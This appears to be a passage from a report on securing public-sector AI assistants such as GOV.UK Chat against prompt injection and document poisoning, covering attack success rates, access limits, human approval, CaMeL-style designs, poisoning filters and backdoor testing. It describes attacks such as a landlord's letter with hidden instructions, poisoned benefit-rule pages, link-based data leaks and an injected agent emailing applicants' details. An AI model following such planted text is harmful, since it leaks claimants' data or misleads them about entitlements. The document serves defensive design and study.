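The choice of model therefore makes a tenfold difference on this test. Repeated attempts also raise the attacker's chances. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the rate for 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, operated a computer through the screen, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Extra safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. If the attempts had been independent, 25 would have made success nearly certain, so almost everything the attacker tried evidently failed on some tasks. In a restricted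 coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Newer models resist attacks much better when combined with filters. In a web browser, 3.7% of attacks succeeded against Opus 5 without added protections. Anthropic then added a scan of incoming text and a block on dangerous actions, and no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios. By the same calculation as for GOV.UK Chat's 508 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test but better in the browser without added protections, where 0.93% of attacks succeeded. An agency choosing a model would therefore need results from a task like its own.

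None of these figures describes the GOV.UK Chat pilot of October 2025, which used the older Claude Sonnet 4. The Government Digital Service built the system so that it can move to newer models, and on this evidence a newer model would usually be harder to attack. But OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that jailbreak resistance got worse in the company's two new models and that the company adjusted what they refuse in response. An agency that changes models therefore needs to repeat its red-teaming before the public uses the new one.

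## Limits on what the assistant can read and do

Filters and training make attacks less likely to succeed, but neither has eliminated the risk from attackers who practise. An operator can instead assume that someone will eventually deceive the model and design the rest of the system so that a deceived model can do little harm.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends this approach. In his December 2025 post, David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that someone with fewer permissions tricks into using them on that person's behalf. For example, a benefit office's assistant becomes a confused deputy if a claimant gets it to open a neighbour's claim, which the assistant can open but the claimant can't. Developers can fix an ordinary program by making it check whose permissions apply to each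 request, but a language model can't do this reliably, so some risk always remains. David C concludes that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that can't tolerate this risk.

To judge how bad an attack could be, he suggests imagining that the attacker can directly use every tool the model can call. An attacker using GOV.UK Chat's tools could search guidance that anyone can read, while one using the tools of an assistant that opens case files and sends email could read those files and write to anyone.

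He also passes on a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". In a benefits office, a caseworker may want to compare a landlord's letter with the tenant's file. The landlord has no right to see the file, so under this rule a model that has read the letter can't open the file.

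### Records, links and addresses

Most of the practical limits are forms of least privilege, which gives each part of a system only the access its task needs, for the shortest time. The strictest form is no access to personal records, which leaves a manipulated model with no tax records to leak. GOV.UK Chat works this way, and Which? reports that the service also stores its data separately from the identities people use to sign in to government services.

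An assistant that can't see users' personal information can give only general answers. The Government Digital Service found that some people in its pilots wanted to speak to an adviser who could see theirs. Seeing this information could also make some answers more accurate. For instance, the right answer to LITRG's winter fuel question depended on other income that the chatbot couldn't see.

A less strict limit lets the assistant open only the logged-in person's file. Ordinary program code has to enforce this. When the model asks for a payment history, the program adds the claim number from the login session, and the model cannot supply a different one. For customer-service chatbots, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests either locking out other customers' data for the whole session or asking for the user's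 credentials before an action.

Confining the assistant to one file protects the neighbour's claim, but planted text can still reach everything in that file. The program could narrow access further by giving the assistant only the fields the task requires. A reply about rent, for example, needs the claimant's name and address but not her medical evidence. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a research system, AirGapAgent, that limits the private data supplied to a conversation in this way. Confinement to one file also has a drawback for caseworkers, because the assistant can't notice when two claims give the same bank account.

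Permissions also tend to grow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate with the NCSC and four other agencies, describes a fictional company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker who takes over a minor connected tool can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. An agency that runs an assistant would therefore need its logs to show who made each request, which documents the assistant had just read, and which files it opened.

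Blocking links and images to unapproved addresses closes the route that ForcedLeak used, as long as someone keeps the approved list current. This should restrict a government service very little, since its answers rarely need to link to anything but official pages. The program could also add the links itself, using the addresses of the passages the search returned, so that the model never writes a link.

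The NCSC's interim advice of August 2026 applies the same idea to the whole network. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, organisations running higher-risk agents should refuse connections by default where possible and allow only the ones a task requires. They should also use short-lived credentials and be able to halt an agent at once. None of this stops the assistant from putting private data in an email it has permission to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an attacker could have the data encoded in invisible characters.

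### Calculations in fixed code

David C wants designers to rely more on safeguards that don't use a language model and so behave the same way every time. He is writing about limits on a system's actions, but the idea also suits tax and benefit calculations. The model can collect the facts from the conversation and pass them to a program that applies the rules officials have written into it.

Consider again the woman with £12,000 in savings, whom a poisoned page told that she had too much to claim Universal Credit. In 2025–26, the real rule treated each £250 above £6,000, or part of £250, as £4.35 of monthly income. A program would work out the reduction in pounds as

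$$\frac{12{,}000-6{,}000}{250}\times 4.35 = 24\times 4.35 = 104.40$$

The program never reads the poisoned page, so the page can't change the £16,000 limit or the £4.35. She would learn that her savings reduce her monthly payment by £104.40, rather than being told not to claim.

Planted text could still make the model pass the wrong savings figure to the program or misreport the program's result. The service can reduce both risks by showing the woman the figures it used and displaying the program's result without having the model rephrase it.

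Someone has to write this code, test it and update it every April, and a mistake in it would affect everyone who used it. It also covers only questions with a definite formula, so it can't determine whether a claimant has a good reason for missing an appointment.

### Human approval

An operator can require a person to approve each message, payment or change to a claim before it takes effect. In principle this stops any harmful action the reviewer can recognise, but the checks can take a lot of staff time. An office that sends 400 replies a day would spend nearly seven hours a day checking them if each check took a minute.

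The main objection is that reviewers will approve requests without looking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming assistant approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone proves little. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

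An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with no project of their own at stake. A caseworker responsible for a real claim might read more carefully, although someone approving routine letters all afternoon is in much the same position as a tester after 50 requests. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

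In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans the assistant showed them but only 3% of individual requests. People seem to read a proposal when it is rare and contains enough detail to judge. A benefits office could therefore send routine acknowledgements from a fixed template without approval, and require approval only for payments, new bank details and letters containing personal information. Ordinary code should generate the approval screen, because a manipulated model could describe a fraudulent change as a correction. The screen should show the old account number beside the new one and name the document that prompted the change.

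### Keeping planted text away from decisions

The limits described so far apply to a single model that reads everything. Another approach is to divide the work so that untrusted text never reaches the part of the system that chooses what to do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The table shows how these patterns apply to a benefits office.

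| Pattern | How it could work | What planted text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "show my payment dates", and never sees the result | A pasted message could select the wrong item on the list |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to its steps before it opens a letter | Change what goes into a step, such as the wording of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each letter and returns only yes or no to "Is this proof of rent?" | Get its own letter sorted wrongly |
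| Dual LLM | One model plans and never reads letters, while another reads letters and has no tools | Distort the text that the reading model produces |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes its steps as a short program | Distort the text that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The system turns the user's message into a search, then removes the message before writing the answer | Influence what the system searches for |

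The patterns near the top are the easiest to secure and the least flexible. An action selector would be enough for questions about payment dates but couldn't explain an unusual decision. Context minimisation would remove the earlier messages that GOV.UK Chat uses to understand a follow-up question.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, combines several of these ideas. Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, published it in 2025. Suppose a caseworker asks a CaMeL assistant to answer a claimant's letter. The planning model sees the caseworker's request but not the letter, and writes a program like this:

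```
letter = open_upload(case)
draft  = reader("Draft a reply to this letter", letter)
send_email(to=case.claimant_email, body=draft)
```

A second model, the reader, drafts the reply but can't call any tools. A third component, the interpreter, is ordinary software that runs the program line by line. If the letter contains an instruction to email someone else, the program doesn't change, because the planning model finished writing it before any component opened the letter.

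The interpreter also labels every piece of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the labels record where the data came from and who may read it. Before each tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against the operator's policies. If a draft contains something from the claimant's medical notes, which only she and the office may read, the interpreter can refuse to send it to her landlord.

CaMeL's protection has gaps. It treats the first request as safe, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists as a weakness, so a prompt that a caseworker copied from a forum could still do damage. A plan can also contain a choice, such as confirming the rent if the letter proves it and asking for more evidence if it doesn't. A fraudulent letter can't add a third option, but it can make the program choose the wrong one.

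### What CaMeL costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinator hands out tasks. They used five models, from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Across 949 attacked tasks per model, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent ran it. The older GPT-4.1 improved most, from 36.1% to 0.5%. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might have.

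On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before it receives any data. It therefore needs descriptions of what each tool will return, which the team had to add by hand.

Other tests found a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that when CaMeL was run on AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents that use tools, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59 but let a few attacks through. CaMeL completed 31% of tasks under attack and 30% without an attack, so its failures came from its own restrictions.

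Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without the policies on who may read what. Those policies matter a great deal in a benefits office, but Garby and Gordon (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching them on halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed. Their own system always enforces its rules, and a computer has checked the proofs that it does so. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

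Even so, CaMeL's main guarantee holds against attackers who adapt, because their text never reaches the planning model. The successors are research systems, and the public accounts of GOV.UK Chat and the US tax agency's Agentforce don't mention such a design.

### A landlord's letter

Suppose a landlord hides instructions in a letter that a claimant uploads as proof of rent, and a caseworker asks the assistant to draft a reply. The table shows what the landlord might try and how far the limits would stop him.

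| What the letter is meant to cause | What stops it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The reply includes another tenant's bank details | The assistant can open only this claimant's file | Her own details are still within reach |
| An image address carries her medical notes to the landlord's server | The block on unapproved addresses | The notes could appear in the reply itself |
| A copy of the reply goes to the landlord | A plan fixed in advance, with the address taken from her file | The address in the file may be out of date |
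| Her housing payment goes to a new account | Human approval | The caseworker may approve it without checking |
| The reply overstates her award | Fixed code works out the amount | The code uses whatever rent figure it receives |
| The reply tells her not to report a pay rise | Only a caseworker who reads the draft | She may follow the advice and owe the money back |

The attack in the last row gets past nearly every limit because the assistant is allowed to read the letter and write to the claimant as part of its job, and the sentence contains nobody's private data. In CaMeL, the reading model could write that sentence and the interpreter would send it to the right person.

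The landlord can also mislead the assistant without hidden instructions. If the rent is £700 and his letter gives it as £950, the assistant is supposed to take the figure from the letter. CaMeL's labels would record that the £950 came from the landlord, which could prompt a caseworker to ask for the tenancy agreement, but they can't show that the figure is wrong. Similarly, if the assistant quotes a poisoned page on savings limits, it has read a document it is allowed to read and repeated a statement it is meant to rely on. Restrictions on what the assistant can read and do control where information goes, but a false rule can cause harm even when it goes only where the operator intended.

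### Pressure for more access

Operators have good reasons to loosen these limits. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service says it is exploring simple transactions through Chat, inspired by Ukraine's government assistant Diia.AI, and ways to pass users to a department's own staff or AI agent. IT Brief UK describes a separate project in which Anthropic and DSIT will build an assistant that guides job seekers through government processes and adapts to their circumstances.

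The guidance the NCSC co-wrote advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Booking a jobcentre appointment might qualify, since a wrong booking is easy to cancel. Changing the account that receives someone's benefit would not, because a claimant could lose a month's income before anyone noticed. An agency could follow the advice and still offer transactions if it added them one at a time and left out those that are hard to reverse.

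Passing users between agents creates a further problem. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each running CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The first agent fetched the data, and the coordinator included a summary of it in a request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, sending instructions and data through separate channels, stopped every attack in their tests and reduced the share of tasks the strongest models completed by less than one further percentage point. If GOV.UK Chat hands a conversation to a tax agent, the two services would need to agree on a similar way to separate the taxpayer's request from text that came from a document.

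In *Know Your Agent*, a consultancy briefing for public services, Loosemore (2026) expects people to send their own AI agents to fill in forms and appeal decisions. Some of these agents will work inside the person's browser, where a service may be unable to tell them from the person. Even if a benefits office restricted its own assistant perfectly, it could still receive a change of bank details from a claimant's agent that a malicious web page had hijacked. Loosemore therefore wants services to limit the action itself, whoever seems to be requesting it, through measures such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the change. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Loosemore (2026) writes that he knew of no senior figure in the UK government who, as of November, had published a position on how public services should deal with such agents.

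## Checks on documents and training data

An assistant with restricted access can still repeat false information from a page it is allowed to read. An agency can reduce that risk by controlling who adds documents and by checking the passages a search returns. The agency has much less control over what the model learned in training.

### Who can publish

GOV.UK Chat searches only pages that officials have published, so the first control is access to publishing accounts. Before the program indexes a page, it also checks for a newer version from the same address, so that a delayed message can't replace current guidance with old text, as *Message Queue consumption* explains. According to *Which GOV.UK Content is used in Chat Search?* (2026), staff can print the list of document types the program accepts with one command. They could use this list to work out which teams can publish text that reaches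 the model.

The filtering leaves about one in seven of GOV.UK's pages in the collection, so an attacker has fewer places to hide a false sentence. But according to DSIT's privacy notice, the filter is meant to keep personal data out of answers. A page on savings limits contains no personal data, so it stays in the collection even if the limit is wrong.

Re-ranking works against planted documents of an unusual type, but not against a false sentence on a main guidance page. The Government Digital Service set the re-ranking weights after reviewing every document type on GOV.UK, but has not published the weights or any cut-off date.

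If an attacker altered a page using a stolen publishing account, the page would pass all these checks, because it would be of an accepted type, in English, in force and the newest version. The agency has to stop the edit before publication. It could require a second official to approve any change to a rate, limit or deadline, so that an attacker would need two accounts. On Budget day, when many pages change at once, this would cause delays unless enough reviewers were available.

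Removing the false text could also fail. When the indexing program encounters an error its developers did not anticipate, it discards the message and does not retry. If that message contained a correction, Chat would keep the false figure even after the website was corrected. After correcting a poisoned page, staff should therefore search the collection itself to confirm that the old passage is gone.

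### Old pages without an owner

A page can become false if no one updates it when the facts change. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a search for the cost of setting up a charity. An AI overview gave the fee as £13 online or £40 by post, but the fees for incorporating a company had risen to £100 and £124 on 1 February 2026. The main GOV.UK page was correct, but the AI had used a neglected one that happened to mention charities.

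A search by the Department for Business and Trade then found 150 guidance pages that had no owner, had not been updated for five years and had received fewer than 11 views in that time. An earlier post from the department, *Content isn't static* (2026), describes how hard it can be to tell who is responsible for a page from its tags alone.

The department chose to redirect the 150 pages instead of adding a warning banner because people in its user research had skipped such banners and it wanted to keep AI tools away from the text. A redirect should also remove a page from GOV.UK Chat, which deletes a page's passages when its address no longer has content of a supported type. Some redirects lead to archived copies, though, and a reader asked in a comment on the post whether AI tools could still find those. The published replies do not answer the question.

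The department is also testing a plan to review pages at least every six months and show the next review date in a box. All the participants in its research so far said the box made them more likely to trust the page. The box would also make a poisoned page more convincing if the attacker left it in place.

### Filtering suspicious passages

Researchers have done little work on protecting the document collection itself. Xu and colleagues found that only 4 of 56 defence papers deal mainly with the integrity and origin of stored documents, although planting content in the collection is the most common attack in their survey. Most defences inspect the passages after the search or change how the model uses them.

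One method looks for passages that are too similar. An attacker who plants several documents for one question often writes them from a template, so their embeddings form a tight cluster. *SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combines this test with a second one. A language model lists each document's purpose, the people and things in it, and the relations it describes, then compares the result with a small set of documents that people have verified. The system removes a document only if both tests flag it.

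The second test matters for official guidance because genuine pages about one benefit share a house style and much of their wording, so a filter that removed every tight cluster could remove the correct guidance. However, a single planted passage forms no cluster, so the rule that both tests must agree would let it through.

SeCon-RAG then uses the model to check whether each remaining passage fits the question and is consistent with the other passages and with what the model learned in training. Si and colleagues tested the system on three question sets and five models, including GPT-4o, and report that it outperformed earlier defences.

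Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, use three filters:

1. A second embedding model sorts the retrieved passages into three clusters, and the program keeps the largest.
2. The program discards a passage if its opening repeats the question almost word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do.
3. A language model answers the question from memory and drops any passage that strongly contradicts its answer, unless the passage contains evidence of a genuine update.

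The team planted five passages for each of the 100 questions in each set and retrieved 50 passages at a time. The table shows the results with the recommended settings, which use the third filter only when the first two disagree. The language model was GPT-3.5, which is old.

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without TRIS | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with TRIS | 3% | 14% | 4% |
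| Correct answers with no attack | 76% | 74% | 82% |
| Correct answers under attack, without TRIS | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with TRIS | 74% | 58% | 76% |

The loss of correct answers is small except on HotpotQA, where it is 16 percentage points. The third filter sometimes removes one of the several documents needed to answer a HotpotQA question. Many benefit questions also need several documents, because entitlement can depend on savings, rent and a partner's income at once.

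Bin Munir and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about TRIS and paraphrased the question instead of repeating it. The second filter then caught almost nothing, and attacks on Natural Questions succeeded 32% of the time. Running the third filter on every question reduced this to 15% but added 16 to 19 seconds to each answer, more than the 10.7 seconds GOV.UK Chat takes to give a whole answer. The team did not test attackers who knew the filters' settings.

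### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which limits how much any one passage can affect the answer, whereas filters have to recognise a bad passage.

In the method's simplest form, the model gets each passage separately and either answers the question from it or replies "I don't know." The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so repeating a keyword within a planted passage doesn't raise its count. The program then asks the model for a final answer, giving it only the keywords that appeared in enough answers, not the passages.

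In the earlier savings example, the planted story that the limit had fallen to £10,000 could mislead a model that read all five passages together. If the model reads each passage alone, the story can affect only one of the five answers, and the majority answer is still the true limit of £16,000, by four to one.

The method can also provide a guarantee, which is easiest to see with a simple vote. Suppose the search returns *k* passages and the attacker can plant at most *k*′ of them. The planted passages push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine ones, and the remaining *k* − *k*′ genuine passages still vote. If the leading answer has *v*₁ of those votes and the next has *v*₂, the leader is certain to win when

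$$v_1-v_2>k'$$

The attacker can add at most *k*′ votes to the runner-up, whatever the planted text contains. In the savings example, one planted passage leaves four genuine ones, all for £16,000. That four-vote lead is greater than the one vote the attacker can add, so even an attacker who knows everything about the defence can't change the result.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when there was no attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It could guarantee a correct answer under attack for 38% of the questions, but not for the other 33% it got right. Xiang and colleagues mostly considered one planted passage among ten. Against actual PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

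An agency could measure the guarantee on test questions but not on live ones, because the calculation requires the right answer and passages known to be genuine. Ten passages also require ten model calls plus a final one, although the ten can run at the same time. The model may answer a question wrongly if it needs facts from two pages and never sees them together. Grouping passages helps but leaves fewer votes. When Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG on HotpotQA, attacks succeeded 1% of the time, but 5% of answers were correct. They describe that as the aggressive end of a trade-off, since other settings filter less.

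### When the rule has changed

Xiang and colleagues say their method requires useful genuine passages to outnumber malicious ones. In tax and benefits, a majority of genuine passages can still be wrong because they are out of date.

In April 2025, the earnings limit for Carer's Allowance, a British benefit for people who look after a disabled person, rose from £151 to £196 a week. Suppose that a week after the change, a woman earning £180 a week asked whether she could claim, and the search returned the updated guidance page and four older pages that still gave £151. A majority vote would tell her that she earned too much. RobustRAG's guarantee would make this worse, because a lead of four to one is big enough for it to protect the wrong answer against one more correct page.

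Now suppose all the genuine pages give £196 and an attacker plants one stating that the limit has just been cut to £160. The vote is again four to one, but this time the majority is right, so counting passages can't distinguish the two cases.

| Method | Four old pages give £151, one new page gives £196 | Four genuine pages give £196, one planted page gives £160 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | £151, wrong | £196, right |
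| Follow the newest date in the text | £196, right | £160, wrong |
| Use only figures in force, with dates signed by the benefits department | £196, right | £196, right |

TRIS has a similar problem. Its first filter groups passages by meaning, so pages about the same limit will probably be grouped together whichever figure they give. Its third filter compares each page with the model's memory, which may contain last year's figure. The exception for genuine updates is meant to keep the new page, but a planted page that announces a change could also qualify.

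Effective dates solve the first case. The agency would store the dates on which each figure starts and stops applying, and the program would ignore figures not in force on the date the question concerns. Someone disputing an overpayment from 2024 needs the limit for 2024, so the agency should label old figures with an end date instead of deleting them.

Dates alone don't solve the second case, because an attacker can invent them. Xiang and colleagues exclude timestamps from their defence for this reason. It would help if the department responsible for the benefit used a secret key to digitally sign a short record of the figure and its dates. The assistant's software would then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check would fail if even one digit had been changed.

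The team that sets the rates should hold the signing key, and ordinary publishing accounts should have no access to it. If the publishing system signed every page automatically, it would sign an attacker's edits too. A signature shows only who approved a figure, so an official's mistake would still have a valid signature. Signing works best for rates, limits and deadlines. The rules on what counts as a good reason for a late appeal would be much harder to reduce to a signed record.

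### Tracing a bad answer

If a false passage gets through, the agency needs to find it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, a method that runs before the model answers. It calculates which words in each passage do most to make the model begin a confident answer. If the same words recur across several passages, it repeats the calculation with those words as the expected answer. Words that still recur trigger an alert, and they often reveal the false answer the attacker wanted.

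In tests with five planted passages per question on six small models, TRACE detected over 90% of attacks in nearly every case at its most sensitive setting. At a more balanced setting, it detected over 80% and raised false alarms on about 13% of ordinary questions. An earlier method, RAGForensics, works backwards from an answer that somebody already suspects. On the three models where Chen and colleagues compared the two, TRACE was faster and detected at least as many attacks.

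TRACE can raise false alarms when genuine passages strongly agree. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the right answer, it did so in 39% of tests. That sample is small, but government websites repeat important rules, so an official service could get many false alarms. TRACE might also miss a lone planted passage, because it looks for words that recur in several passages. It also needs access to the model's internal workings, which customers of a hosted commercial model generally don't have. An agency could run TRACE on a small open model beside its main one, but the two models might respond to different words.

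Ordinary records would often be enough to trace a false answer to the page it came from. The Government Digital Service stores each conversation, along with details of the model's responses. If a claimant reports a false limit, staff could check the editing history of the pages linked in the answer, then search the stored answers for others that used the same page. For this to work after a page is corrected, the record has to include the exact passage the model read, since the live page will have changed. Users sign in and have a conversation history, so the service might be able to warn the people affected.

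### Training data and the supplier

An agency that fine-tunes a model can keep a provenance record, which shows where each example came from, who wrote it and who approved it. It can also store a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents. The hash would reveal a later change but not an example that was false when it arrived. If a contractor turns out to be dishonest, the agency can use the provenance record to find and remove that contractor's examples, then retrain the model.

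The agency can't check the pretraining data of a model it buys, because the supplier holds that data. It can ask the supplier what kinds of sources it used, how it screened them, who wrote the fine-tuning examples and what tests for backdoors it ran. Written answers let the agency hold the supplier to its claims, but they aren't independent evidence that the claims are true.

Testing for a backdoor is difficult without knowing the trigger. A tester can ask the same question with and without a suspected trigger, such as the name of a benefit or a tax office, and compare the answers. This could find a backdoor tied to an obvious subject, but it would almost certainly miss one tied to an arbitrary string like those in the 250-document study, because there are too many strings to try.

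A fixed set of questions can detect harmful changes whatever their cause. GOV.UK Chat's developers have some sets of questions with ideal answers and others that test whether the router directs questions correctly. They use both only for testing and have not published them. According to the Government Digital Service, staff also scored 419 whole conversations from the web pilot. Such conversations could supply realistic wording for new test questions.

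If a test set is to detect poisoning, its ideal answers should come from the law or from the officials who set the rates. If staff copied them from a poisoned page, a false answer would pass. The set should also include applied questions, such as what to do when a VAT deadline falls on a Sunday, since a model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it. Running some questions with search switched off would show what the model has learned, though the public would never see those answers.

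The agency should run the whole set before it changes models. GOV.UK Chat's pilot specified a dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, so the developers knew which model they had tested. Documents change far more often than models, and at 10.7 seconds an answer, running 500 questions one at a time would take about an hour and a half, which is reasonable overnight but not after every edit. The indexing program already compares new passages with stored ones, so it could trigger only the questions that depend on a changed passage. If an answer changes when the rule hasn't, someone should investigate.

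### Official guidance and what an agency can verify

*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, recommends that organisations track where their data came from, use hashes to detect tampering and use digital signatures to authenticate changes. Britain's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) says developers should also document where they obtained public training data, because poisoning may be discovered only after training. In the European Union, the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems include measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Those rules cover systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, but probably not a chatbot that only explains published guidance.

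A public agency can carry out many of these steps without relying on anyone else, but the supplier's training remains largely closed to it.

| Area | What the agency can verify itself | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing | Who has an account, who approved each change | That the second official read the change properly |
| Document collection | Whether stored passages match the live pages | The controls of any outside body that supplies guidance |
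| Fine-tuning data | The recorded origin of each example, and whether a file has changed since | That each contributor wrote honestly |
| Supplier's model | The version in use and its answers to the agency's own questions | The contents of the pretraining data and the absence of a hidden backdoor |

A government could narrow the last gap by asking a specialist body to examine a supplier's model and training records in confidence on behalf of all its agencies. A tax office is unlikely to have the staff or bargaining power to do this alone. In Britain, the AI Security Institute would be an obvious candidate for the work.
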